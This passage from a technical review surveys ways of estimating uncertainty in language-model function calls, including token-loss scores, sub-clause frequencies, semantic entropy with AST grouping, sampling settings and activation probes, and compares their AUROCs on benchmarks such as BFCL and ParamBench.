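An automatic schema check could catch just over half of these errors. About 87% of the remaining errors would be wrong values, and the rest would be unneeded calls. An error like `year=1882` illustrates the method well, but a schema check would catch it, so it is a poor example of the errors for which an uncertainty score is most needed.

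Wrong values make up an even larger share of errors in stronger models. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, audited the failed calls of seven leading models and found that only 2.1% broke the schema. The rest followed the schema but had wrong values. They gave each model the right function and asked only for its arguments, so their results don't cover mistakes in choosing a function.

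The ParamBench benchmark has 1,022 requests for 81 functions that manage cloud networks. Its five levels of difficulty depend on how deeply the arguments are nested, whether one argument determines which others the call needs, and how many values come from the results of earlier calls. In one of the hardest requests, a user wants performance data for a database between 03:00 and 09:00 Beijing time. The database's identifier appears only in the result of an earlier call. The function expects UTC, so the correct start time is 19:00 on the previous day. A call with a start time of 03:00 UTC would fit the schema but return the wrong data.

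*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) found a similar pattern in model-generated test scenarios. A small Gemini model wrote scenarios for seven sets of tools, including the calls an agent ought to make, and a larger one graded 391 records. The choice of tools was perfect in 77% of the records, but the arguments were perfect in only 42%. The accuracy of values was the lowest-rated aspect in 223 records, followed by relevance in 44, while the parameter's name was rated lowest in 11. A judge model from another company also found inaccurate values to be the most common fault in arguments.

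This evidence is weaker than that from the other two studies. The errors come from test scenarios that a model wrote, not from calls that an agent made for a user, and no human checked the grades. The judge also had instructions to give a value no credit if its parameter had the wrong name, which may slightly inflate the count of value errors.

Their examples do show how an error can leave little trace in the tokens. Redis, a data store, has a `set` command with an optional expiry time. The model often left it out even when the scenario implied that the data should be temporary. A missing argument has no tokens of its own, so doubt about it could appear only at the closing bracket, where the model could have written a comma instead. The rules keep that bracket, but if the model gave almost no probability to adding an expiry time, the bracket has a probability of almost 1 and the score doesn't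 rise.

Several Git functions have a parameter called `ref`, which can mean the commit to start from, the version to compare against or the object to show, depending on the function. A model may generate the right parameter name with certainty but give it the wrong value. Git's functions have an average of 11.2 parameters, most of them optional, and Git had the lowest average score for arguments of the seven sets.

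### Scoring each part separately

If most errors are in argument values, it helps to know which value is uncertain. G-NLL is a sum over tokens, so it can be split into one loss for the function's name and one for each argument without new computation. An application could then ask the user about the uncertain argument instead of rejecting the whole call. Separate scores would also keep the free text of an email's body from obscuring uncertainty about the recipient's address.

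Results on ParamBench show that a single label for the whole call can hide how many of its arguments are right. Without examples in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken, got only 29.4% of the calls completely right. It scored 77.2% on individual arguments, using a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing ones. The scores can differ this much because one wrong argument makes the whole call wrong. If a call had five arguments, each with an independent 77% chance of being right, all five would be right only 27% of the time.

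Yu and colleagues also scored arguments one at a time. The log-probability of an argument's tokens distinguished right values from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.914, and a probe applied just before the model writes the value reached 0.986. These figures are not comparable with the 0.76 for whole BFCL calls, because the task is different and many individual arguments are easy. The probe also did not transfer well beyond its training data, and its AUROC fell to between 0.71 and 0.77 on another benchmark.

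They used the separate scores to assemble better calls, sampling several calls for each request and taking each value from the call in which the probe rated it highest. For untuned Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of completely correct calls by 7.5 percentage points over greedy decoding. Choosing the whole call with the highest probe score gained 6.1 points, while choosing by log-probability lowered the share.

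They score a whole call by averaging the probe's probabilities over its arguments, which can hide a low probability for one argument. If nine arguments have a probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.1, the average is 0.91. The call would pass the threshold of 0.9 that they typically use to select calls for training, even though it is very likely wrong. The product and the minimum of the probabilities would both be 0.1. An average is reasonable for comparing several versions of the same call but risky for deciding whether to run one.

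Token probabilities are also limited when one argument depends on another. In one of ParamBench's functions, the parameter `NextHopType` specifies what kind of device should receive network traffic next, and one of its values requires a second parameter, `NextHopId`. If the model chooses the wrong type, it may then confidently add or omit the identifier because that fits the type it chose. A low loss for an argument shows only that the argument fits the earlier part of the call.

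### Sub-clause frequencies in text-to-SQL

Counting how often each part recurs across several outputs avoids some of this dependence on order. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for database queries in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*. In an SQL query, the `SELECT` clause names the columns to return, the `FROM` clause names the tables, and the `WHERE` clause sets conditions.

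For each question, the method generates 20 queries. Ten come from nucleus sampling, which draws at random from only the more probable tokens. The other ten come from beam search, which extends several promising queries at once and returns the most probable ones. A parser divides each query into clauses, and the method counts how many of the 20 contain each clause of the chosen query.

In one example, the model should have returned an invoice number but selected a shipment identifier instead. The wrong `SELECT` clause had a frequency of 0.15, or three queries in 20. Its low frequency indicates which part of the query is wrong.

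The whole query would also have had a low frequency here, since a query can't recur more often than its rarest clause. But counting whole queries works less well when there are many clauses. If a correct query has five clauses and each recurs independently in 80% of the outputs, the whole query recurs in only about 33%. A long correct query can then look much like a wrong one, even though none of its clauses is rare.

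The method combines the frequencies with an extension of Platt scaling:

```
confidence = sigmoid(w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + wₘsₘ)
sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)
```

Each *s* is the frequency of one type of clause under one way of generating queries, so five types of clause and two ways of generating queries give ten frequencies. The weights *w* are fitted to queries already labelled correct or incorrect, and they allow some clauses to count more than others. Suppose `SELECT` has a frequency of 0.15 and the other four clauses each have 0.95. A plain average would be 0.79, which looks fairly safe. If queries with a low `SELECT` frequency were usually wrong in the labelled data, the fitted formula would give a much lower confidence.

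On the Spider and BIRD benchmarks, this method was better calibrated and better at detecting errors than ordinary Platt scaling. It requires 20 outputs per question, and the number of labelled examples it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of frequencies. Liu and colleagues used about 1,000 labelled examples for each benchmark.

The same approach could work for function calls, with arguments in place of clauses, but the formula would be harder to fit. SQL has a small number of clause types that recur across queries, so the weight given to a rare `SELECT` can be fitted on existing databases and applied to new ones. Each function has its own parameters, and a weight fitted for `amount` doesn't help with `NextHopId`. A bank with a dozen functions could fit a formula for each. A general assistant with thousands would need broader categories, such as function names, required arguments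 and optional arguments. Whether weights for such categories would carry over from one function to another is untested.

### When some mistakes matter more

The restricted version of G-NLL gives every token it keeps the same weight. Ye and colleagues describe the method as related to earlier proposals to weight the words of a written answer by their relevance. Equal weighting is a limitation for applications in which some arguments matter much more than others.

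Suppose a company's assistant pays invoices and labels each payment for the accounts. A wrong label costs about 2 euros of a bookkeeper's time, and a wrong amount costs 500 euros on average. The table compares two calls, assuming well-calibrated probabilities.

| | Amount is right | Label is right | G-NLL | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call A | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.377 | €10.60 |
| Call B | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.377 | €150.04 |

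G-NLL is the same for both calls, so no threshold on it can separate them, even though the expected loss from running call B is about 14 times as high.

The weights that Liu and colleagues fit don't solve this problem. They reflect how well doubt about a clause predicts that a query is wrong, and the data used to fit them doesn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones. If the assistant's data contained many wrong labels and few wrong amounts, the fitted formula might even give more weight to the label than to the amount. BFCL's checker and ParamBench's score for individual arguments also weight all arguments equally, so better results on either could come entirely from avoiding mistakes that do little harm.

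Someone who knows the application has to set the costs. A developer could mark `amount` and `recipient` as critical in the schema and set a stricter uncertainty limit for each. Estimating the expected cost, as in the table, also requires calibrated probabilities for each argument, and therefore test calls with each argument labeled separately. Ye and colleagues' benchmark has one label per response, so it can't show whether a score would catch wrong amounts.

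## Sampling several calls and grouping the equivalent ones

A developer can also give the model the same request several times and measure how much the calls differ. Semantic entropy, which works this way, did well on written answers. On function calls, Ye and colleagues found that it gave no clear advantage with ten sampled calls over the token probabilities of one greedy call. This is partly because ten samples often agree completely, making the entropy zero, even when the model gives other calls some probability.

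### Entropy, counts and the majority

The application first samples *J* calls for the same request. A program sorts them into *K* groups of equivalent calls and gives each group a weight *w*, and the weights sum to 1. The scores are then:

```
entropy = −(w₁ ln w₁ + w₂ ln w₂ + ... + w_K ln w_K)

by count:        w_k = (number of samples in group k) / J
by probability:  w_k = S_k / (S₁ + S₂ + ... + S_K)
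                 S_k = summed probabilities of the samples in group k

majority frequency = the largest weight by count
```

Semantic entropy weights the groups by probability, while discrete semantic entropy weights them by count and needs only the text of the calls. Both are zero when all the samples fall into one group. Majority frequency increases with agreement, reaching 1 when all the samples agree.

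Suppose the bank's customer again has two contacts called Maria and asks to send "Maria" 250 euros. Ten samples might look like this:

| Sampled call | Times drawn | Probability of the string |
|---|---|---|
| `transfer_money(amount=250, recipient='Maria Keller')` | 4 | 0.40 |
| `transfer_money(amount=250, recipient="Maria Keller")` | 2 | 0.16 |
| `transfer_money(recipient='Maria Keller', amount=250)` | 1 | 0.06 |
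| `transfer_money(amount=250, recipient='Maria Santos')` | 2 | 0.20 |
| `transfer_money(amount=250, recipient="Maria Santos")` | 1 | 0.08 |

Grouping by exact string gives five groups, with count-based weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.47 and the majority frequency is 0.4. AST matching ignores the quotation marks and the order of the arguments, so it gives two groups, with seven calls for Keller and three for Santos. The entropy falls to 0.61 and the majority frequency rises to 0.7.

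If the customer had only one Maria, the model might still write five versions of the same transfer in the same proportions. The exact-string entropy would again be 1.47, although every call would do the same thing. With AST matching, the entropy would be zero.

Weighting the AST groups by probability gives an entropy of 0.49. In Ye and colleagues' formula, every sample adds the probability of its string to its group, so the first call in the table counts four times. A likely string therefore gains weight both from its higher probability and from being sampled more often. If each distinct string counted once, the group weights would be 0.69 and 0.31, and the entropy would be 0.62.

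The choice between these formulas hardly matters in practice. On all ten sets of BFCL requests, the average AUROC of count-based entropy is within 0.01 of that of probability-weighted entropy, and the average AUROC of majority frequency is within 0.01 of that of count-based entropy. Ye and colleagues conclude that most of the information comes from the grouping.

### Choosing the grouping rule

Ye and colleagues tested the original grouping method, which uses an entailment model, on the calls that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for the four pooled tasks. Its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.75 for exact string matching, and the entailment comparisons added hours of processing. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model and one set of requests, but the gap is large.

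One possible reason comes from *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), which tested uncertainty scores on 1,711 programming problems. For more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, the entailment model put all the sampled programs into a single group, including programs that did different things. The entropy was then zero whether or not the program was correct, and the AUROC was close to 0.5 in most cases. Two transfers to different Marias also share nearly all their text, so an entailment model may merge them too. This is a guess, because Ye and colleagues don't report how many groups their entailment model formed.

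AST matching works better than exact string matching. It raised the average AUROC on the four pooled tasks from 0.72 to 0.74 and improved the average on all eight sets of answerable requests. When Ye and colleagues compared the two rules model by model, the median difference favoured AST matching on nine of the ten sets. The difference was statistically significant only on Parallel (p = 0.023), though the p-value for the four pooled tasks was just above the usual threshold (p = 0.055).

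AST matching was slightly worse only on Simple and Irrelevance. For an Irrelevance request, some samples may be refusals written as sentences. Exact matching puts each differently worded refusal into its own group, which raises the entropy and helps flag the unwanted call. A rule that treated all refusals as equivalent would lose this accidental advantage.

Researchers can also group sampled programs by behaviour. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) runs each program on a set of test inputs and groups those that produce identical outputs. This only approximates equivalence, because two programs in the same group might differ on an input outside the set. The method also can't be used on calls that make real bank transfers, because running each sample would move money.

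### What ten samples miss

Suppose only one token in a transfer is uncertain, and the model gives "Keller" a probability of 0.97 and "Santos" 0.03. The chance that ten samples all name Keller is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. In those cases the entropy estimated from the samples is zero, as it would be if the model had no doubt, whereas G-NLL is 0.03 every time.

That is a low score, but ranking depends only on the order of the scores. If "Keller" has a probability of 0.999 in a second transfer, G-NLL always gives the first transfer the higher score. With ten samples, both sampled entropies are zero 73% of the time. If a tie counts as half, as in an AUROC, the sampled entropy orders the pair correctly only 63% of the time.

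The entropy estimate is also imprecise when the samples disagree. The exact entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.97 and 0.03 is 0.13. The count-based estimate from ten samples is zero if they all agree and 0.33 if one of them names Santos. With two possible groups, ten samples can produce only six different estimates.

Weighting by probability doesn't help when the samples agree. Ten identical calls form one group whose normalised weight is 1, whether the string had a probability of 0.97 or 0.6. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, identify this normalisation as a flaw. In their example, a model is asked whose coronation a march was written for. The five sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in another. The semantic entropy is the same in both, although the model would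 more often give an answer outside the sample in the second.

Their remedy spreads the missing probability over the possible meanings, including one that stands for every answer not yet sampled. For ten identical transfers whose string has a probability of 0.97, it would split the missing 0.03 equally between Keller and "anything else", giving weights of 0.985 and 0.015 and an entropy of about 0.08 instead of zero. When all the samples are the same string, the score depends only on that string's probability, so it would rank such calls in the same order as G-NLL. When the samples differ only in punctuation, it would add their probabilities, which G-NLL can't do. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found that the method beat seven others on short written answers, but they didn't test it on function calls.

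Aichberger and colleagues give a more general argument that entropy is hard to estimate from samples. Let *P* be the total probability of the outputs that are nearly as likely as the most likely one. To draw at least one of them with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to take

```
N ≥ ln(1/δ) / P
```

samples. If *P* is 0.6, five samples suffice for 95% certainty. To estimate the entropy of the ungrouped outputs to within ε, their guarantee requires

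```
N ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
```

samples, where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest log-probabilities an output can have. With a range of 5 and an allowed error of 0.1, that is about 4,600 samples. The second formula covers the worst case, and far fewer samples would often be enough. But the difference also appeared in a simulation with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and outputs of four tokens, small enough to compute the exact values. Greedy decoding usually came close to the probability of the most likely output, while the entropy estimates still varied considerably with several samples.

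### G-NLL against sampled entropy

The table compares G-NLL with semantic entropy under both grouping rules. The first three columns of numbers are AUROCs averaged over eight models. The median difference is the median across models of G-NLL's AUROC minus the AST-grouped entropy's AUROC.

| Requests | G-NLL | Entropy, exact strings | Entropy, AST groups | Median difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
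| Simple | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | +0.023 | 0.383 |
| Multiple | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 | +0.006 | 0.641 |
| Parallel | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 | +0.033 | 0.312 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.032 | 0.461 |
| Simple and Multiple | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | +0.018 | 0.461 |
| Simple and Parallel | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | +0.018 | 0.383 |
| Multiple and Parallel-Multiple | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | +0.019 | 0.461 |
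| All four tasks | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 | +0.021 | 0.312 |
| Simple and Irrelevance | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | +0.061 | 0.008 |
| All four and Irrelevance | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 | +0.040 | 0.039 |

The median result is better for G-NLL on all ten sets, but the difference is significant only on the two that include unanswerable requests. On Simple and Irrelevance, G-NLL had the higher AUROC for all eight models. On the answerable requests, the data are consistent with a small advantage for G-NLL or none, and sampling must have done better for some models. Entropy also does better than plain G-NLL on answerable requests when an application rejects only its most uncertain calls.

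The evidence therefore supports only the claim that ten samples didn't help with the default settings, not that one sample is better than ten. Ten samples also take extra computation, while G-NLL adds almost none to the one call the application has to generate anyway.

Predictive entropy, which averages the token losses over all ten samples without grouping them, had an AUROC of only 0.68 on the four pooled tasks. On Simple and Irrelevance, it scored 0.79, higher than semantic entropy. AVG, which also divides by length, did relatively well on that set too.

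### More samples or a higher temperature

If too much agreement is the problem, drawing more samples or making them more random should help. Ye and colleagues varied both for the AST-grouped entropy. The table adds the chance that all the samples choose the token whose probability is 0.97, assuming a single alternative has the other 0.03.

| Temperature | Samples | Chance that all agree | Change in AUROC, all four tasks | Change in AUROC, Simple and Irrelevance |
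|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 99% | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 5 | 86% | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 74% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 54% | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| 1 | 30 | 40% | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| 1 | 40 | 30% | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 39% | +0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 7% | −0.01 | −0.03 |

The AUROC on the answerable requests rises as agreement between the samples becomes less likely, but only up to a point. Ten samples at a temperature of 1.5 and thirty at a temperature of 1 have about the same chance of missing the model's uncertainty, and they give similar gains. This fits the explanation that the default setting misses small amounts of uncertainty. At temperatures of 2 and above, the gains disappear, probably because the sampler starts to pick tokens to which the model gave very low probability, so the samples disagree even on calls about which the model was rightly confident.

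Sampling at a temperature of 1.5 or drawing thirty samples closes the entropy's gap with G-NLL on the answerable requests. On the four pooled tasks, the entropy reaches 0.78 with the first change and 0.77 with the second, compared with 0.76 for plain G-NLL and 0.78 for G-NLL restricted to decision-carrying tokens. When unanswerable requests are included, the entropy remains 0.02 to 0.06 behind plain G-NLL.

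The comparison slightly favours the tuned entropy, because the researchers can see which temperature worked best on the same requests they report results for. G-NLL has no setting to tune. A developer using the entropy would have to find a good temperature on separate labelled calls, and that temperature might change with the model.

The extra samples also require more computation. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, generating ten samples took about 4.5 times as long as generating the greedy outputs. The increase was less than tenfold, presumably because data-centre GPUs can produce many outputs at once. A phone has less capacity for this, and thirty samples would be a lot of computation for an improvement of 0.01 over a score that needs no extra samples.

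### Does sampling do better on free text?

Ye and colleagues contrast their result with findings on written answers, where methods such as semantic entropy perform strongly. But Aichberger and colleagues had already found that G-NLL competes with sampling on written answers too. They tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, elementary maths problems and Google search questions, and compared G-NLL with five entropy scores computed from ten samples.

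G-NLL had the highest average AUROC, at 0.721. Discrete semantic entropy came second with 0.707, and ordinary semantic entropy had 0.690. G-NLL did best in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and labelling method, including 10 of the 12 with short answers but only 3 of the 6 with full-sentence answers. Wording probably contributes to this difference, since a full sentence gives the model more ways to say the same thing.

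The labels may have helped G-NLL a little. For half of the short-answer results, a program judged correctness by word overlap with a reference answer. Santilli and colleagues found that this kind of label can favour scores related to length. With those labels, G-NLL beat the best sampling score by 0.013 on average. When a language model judged the same kind of answer, the lead was 0.005, which is the safer estimate.

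On the trivia questions, the loss of the greedy answer was a much better score than the loss of one randomly sampled answer. Beam search, which explores more candidates to find the most likely output, improved the score only slightly. If an application samples its calls, the summed loss of the sampled call may therefore not work as well as G-NLL.

G-NLL matches or beats entropy for both function calls and prose, so the contrast between the two is weaker than it first appears. They differ mainly in the grouping rule, since entailment is useful for prose but did badly on calls.

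### Computer programs, where sampling wins

Bouchard and colleagues found the opposite for whole programs. They had five closed models from OpenAI and Google write Python, Java and SQL, and drew ten samples per problem at a temperature of 1. To group the programs, they used Gemini-2.5-Flash instead of an entailment model, asking it whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. They call the entropy over the resulting groups functional entropy. Scores based on these groups had the highest AUROC in 11 of 15 combinations of model and language.

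The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five models. The score based on the most uncertain token uses the entropy of the leading alternatives at that position.

| Language | Functional entropy | Most uncertain token | Average token probability (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.83–0.86 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.58–0.76 |
| Java | 0.63–0.70 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.55–0.64 |
| SQL | 0.67–0.84 | 0.62–0.71 | 0.53–0.68 |

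This doesn't contradict the results for function calls, because Bouchard and colleagues didn't test G-NLL. Their sequence probability divides by length, so it is the counterpart of AVG. Dividing by length can matter a great deal. In Ramachandran and Sarawagi's SQL tests, the product of the token probabilities clearly outperformed the geometric mean. Functional entropy might still beat the product, but Bouchard and colleagues didn't compare the two.

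Sampled programs also have more chances to diverge than samples of a short call whose values come from the request. A programming problem can be solved in many ways, and wrong solutions tend to be wrong in different ways. The number of groups for a Python problem ranged from one to eleven, the highest possible number when the original program is counted with the samples.

Some of the models also reason before they answer, including Gemini-2.5-Pro, on which the average token probability did worst for both Python and SQL. The probabilities of the program's own tokens may miss the part of such a model's uncertainty that arises in its reasoning. Sampling could have the same advantage with function calls. If the reasoning settles on Maria Keller in 60% of runs and Maria Santos in 40%, ten samples, each with its own reasoning, would split about six to four, even if every call gives its chosen name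 a probability of 0.99. Ye and colleagues made their comparison without reasoning, so it may not hold for models that reason first.

The judge that compares the programs sometimes groups programs that differ, but it more often separates equivalent ones. Bouchard and colleagues checked its groups by running the programs, and in 93% to 97% of groups with more than one member, all the members gave matching results. For Python, the judge separated 10% to 18% of the equivalent programs from the largest group of their kind. For SQL, the upper bound on this share was 42% to 45%. These splits raise the entropy of correct outputs, which leads to false alarms.

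Grouping eleven programs by equivalence takes up to 55 comparisons. For GPT-4o on a Python problem, these comparisons cost between 0.2 and 1 cent, while the ten samples cost 3.6 cents. In most cases, the AUROC with five samples was within 0.01 to 0.02 of the AUROC with ten. For function calls, AST matching makes most of the comparisons for free. A language model would be needed only for values that a program can't compare, such as "NYC" and "New York" or the text of an email.

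### When the model hides its token probabilities

Without token probabilities, a developer can't compute G-NLL but can still use the count-based entropy or majority frequency. On BFCL, these two scores were only slightly less accurate than G-NLL for answerable requests. With AST groups, both had an average AUROC of 0.74 on the four pooled tasks, compared with 0.76 for G-NLL. The gap was larger on Simple and Irrelevance, where the count-based entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 and G-NLL had 0.81.

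In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern by a different method. They ran three small open models two to five times on each request and trained a classifier to decide from the differences between runs whether to withhold the calls. Their score is the number of correct results minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total, with withheld calls counting as zero. The table shows some results for Llama-3.2-3B.

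| Requests | No filter | Filter using text only | Filter using text and token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Python | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.738 |
| Parallel | 0.570 | 0.625 | 0.680 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.320 | 0.465 | 0.505 |
| Simple, Java | −0.100 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| Irrelevance | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.217 |

Token probabilities improved the filter on most sets, and by far the most on Irrelevance. Without them, the filter barely helped on Irrelevance and did more harm than good on the simple Python requests. Comparing samples seems to be worse at revealing calls that the model shouldn't have made than at revealing any other kind of error.

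The comparison has two limitations. The text-only filter measures distances between numerical representations of the calls instead of grouping them by AST, so it may miss a small but important change such as a different surname. The training questions were reworded requests from BFCL's four Python tasks, which probably inflates the results on those tasks. The Irrelevance result is more convincing because Irrelevance wasn't part of the training data.

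Counting can also give many calls the same score. If all ten samples agree for 70% of requests, those calls all have an entropy of zero, and no threshold can separate the riskier ones from the rest. The developer can hold back at most the other 30%, or draw more samples to break some of the ties.

Ye and colleagues tested only entropy-based sampling methods and majority frequency, so their results don't show how useful sampling is in general. They list several alternatives they didn't test. DegMat, Eccentricity and EigenValue build a graph of how similar the samples are, so two calls that differ in one of five arguments count as closer than two calls to different functions. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) also uses degrees of similarity instead of strict groups. EigenScore measures the spread of the model's internal activations across the samples, and CoCoA combines the similarity of the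 samples with the probability of the original output.

Finer measures of similarity could help when samples differ, but they add no information when all ten calls are identical. Even the activations would be the same, because the model would have processed the same tokens each time. CoCoA might avoid this problem. The version that Bouchard and colleagues tested on programs multiplies the length-normalised probability by the average similarity, so the score still varies with the token probabilities when all the samples agree. It didn't have the highest AUROC for any model or language in their experiments, though the outputs there varied more than function calls usually do. CoCoA also needs token probabilities, which many companies withhold.

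The samples can also improve the call itself. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration* (2026) samples several candidates at each step of a multi-step task and takes the most common one. The resulting tool calls were substantially more accurate than those from greedy decoding, and the number of samples made little difference. A developer who already samples for this reason can compute the majority frequency without drawing more samples. Because the most common call then runs instead of the greedy one, the developer would have to label those calls and measure the AUROC again.

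## Using hidden states, self-assessment or a second model

Token probabilities and repeated samples measure uncertainty from the model's output. A developer can also read the model's internal activations, ask the model whether its function call is correct, or have a second model check the call. These methods can find errors that token probabilities miss, but each has added requirements, such as labelled function calls, access to the model's weights or more model queries.

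### How to make a probe

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. The model computes its token probabilities from the last layer only, so the earlier layers may contain signs of an error that the probabilities don't show.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for such signs. Yeats and colleagues make one in four steps:

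1. The model writes calls for several hundred requests, and a checker labels each call correct or wrong.
2. A program records one layer's activations at the last token of each call, because by then the model has processed the request, the schemas and the whole call.
3. A logistic regression learns from 70% of the calls to predict the labels.
4. The remaining 30% show how well the predictions work on new calls.

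The logistic regression has one weight for each activation:

```
probability that the call is wrong = sigmoid(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + w_d z_d)
```

The *z* values are the activations, and the fit determines the weights *w* and the constant *b*. With 750 requests, the probe learns thousands of weights from 525 training calls, of which only about 70 are wrong. The fit therefore penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the training calls.

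How the activations are summarised seems to matter little. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, compared ten ways of summarising the last layer of Qwen-7B, including using the last token alone and averaging over all tokens. All ten gave AUROCs between 0.716 and 0.721.

The labels matter more, because a probe learns to predict the checker's verdicts, including the wrong ones. For example, if the checker wrongly rejects lists in an unusual order, the probe can learn to flag such lists, and a test with the same checker will count this as a success.

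### Probes on BFCL

Yeats and colleagues built probes for the 14 most accurate of their 18 models. For most of these models, the AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers and highest in the middle and late ones. The AUROC was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion. Better accuracy doesn't seem to explain the difference, because accuracy and AUROC were almost uncorrelated among the nine smaller models.

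Even the better probes raise many false alarms. When the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the errors, probes in the later layers of the 70-billion-parameter models also flagged about 34% of the correct calls. For the smaller models, the figure was 50% to 60%. If the bank's assistant makes 1,000 calls and 100 are wrong, a probe on a large model at that threshold would flag 90 wrong calls and about 306 correct ones.

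The programming language of the request may account for part of the AUROC. The models get Java and JavaScript requests wrong much more often than Python ones. Labeling every Java or JavaScript request risky and every Python request safe, without any information about the call itself, would give an AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen3-8B and about 0.72 for the combined results of all 14 models. Activations almost certainly reveal the programming language, so a probe could learn this rule. Yeats and colleagues don't report a separate AUROC for Python, which would show how much the probes add. They also don't compare the probes with token probabilities.

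They did test whether a probe can detect kinds of error that were missing from its training data. They trained one probe on wrong values, missing arguments and unparseable output, then tested it on unneeded calls, invented names and values of the wrong type. They also trained on the second group and tested on the first. For many models, the AUROC was above 0.75 in both directions, and it was 0.05 to 0.1 higher for the large models. This is encouraging, because a developer can't collect examples of every mistake. The programming language could have helped here too.

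Training a model specifically for function calls may make its errors harder to detect. Yeats and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Hermes-3, which has the same base model but more training on tool use. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.90 to 0.95 for the Llama model and 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes-3. The difference could also be because most of the Llama model's errors were values of the wrong type, and a probe can learn one very common mistake more easily than many rare ones.

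Healy and colleagues had weaker results with a small neural network on the last layer. They tested three models, each on up to 2,411 calls to tools such as calculators and loan planners. The network's accuracy was between 73% and 86%, but it caught only 53% to 62% of the wrong calls. For Qwen-7B, it classified 74% of calls correctly, but accepting every call would have been right 83% of the time.

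Two methods that ran each request three times and measured agreement were about 94% accurate, with almost no false alarms. They caught more of the wrong calls than Healy and colleagues' network did for GPT-OSS-20B (79% against 53%) and Llama-3.1-8B (73% against 61%). The network caught more only for Qwen-7B (62% against about 45%). Healy and colleagues write that their network has higher recall, meaning that it catches more of the errors, but the recall they compare is an average over correct and wrong calls.

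The comparison is rough because the two methods were probably scored on different calls. For Llama-3.1-8B, 43% of the network's test calls were wrong. A method that missed 27% of those wrong calls could be at most 89% accurate, but sampling's published accuracy is 93.5%.

### Reading the choice before the model writes

A warning can also come before the model writes anything. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* computes a vector for each tool by averaging the activations at the end of the prompt over a few example requests for that tool. It then measures how similar a new request's activations are to each vector. If the two highest similarities are almost equal, the model is more likely to choose the wrong tool.

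This gap had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.78 on four models. These figures are imprecise because the models made few errors. For Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC was 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 0.90. On three of the four models, the gap did better than comparing the first-token probabilities of the two leading names. Adding up the probabilities of every candidate's full name worked about as well as the gap, but it took more than twice as long as processing the prompt, while computing the gap adds less than a tenth of a millisecond.

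This method suits an assistant with many distinct tools. Tools with nearly the same meaning, such as `send_email` and `send_message`, are hard to tell apart because their vectors are nearly parallel. The gap also comes too early to reflect doubt about a particular argument. If the bank's assistant correctly chooses `transfer_money`, a wide gap doesn't show that it will pay the right Maria.

It seems easier to predict from activations whether a request needs a tool. The probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* did this with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, but a necessary call can still be wrong.

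### Comparing the drafts in earlier layers

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, use the layers in a different way. They suspected that a call is more trustworthy if it takes shape gradually over the later layers than if it changes drastically in the last few. Their method, MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), measures this as follows:

1. The model writes a call with greedy decoding.
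2. A program takes the activations of each earlier layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer into token probabilities. Choosing the most probable token at every position gives one draft of the call per layer.
3. A separate language model measures how similar each draft is to the final call.
4. A classifier combines these similarities with the probability of the call and outputs a confidence that the call is correct.

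The drafts from the first two-thirds of the layers look mostly random. After that they come closer to the final call, although the last layer still changes them a lot.

The researchers tested MICE on three Llama models with requests for 50 APIs. They used 1,500 calls for training and 750 for testing. GPT-3.5-turbo had generated the reference calls, and a call counted as correct only if it matched its reference exactly. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to recognize calls that look like GPT-3.5-turbo's.

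### A metric that counts the cost of mistakes

A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence score useful, so Subramani and colleagues also measure what an application would gain by acting on it. They call the measure expected tool-calling utility. A correct call that runs earns 1 credit, a call that doesn't run earns 0, and a wrong call that runs costs *c* credits. If *p* is the confidence that the call is correct, the expected gain from running it is

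```
p − c(1 − p)
```

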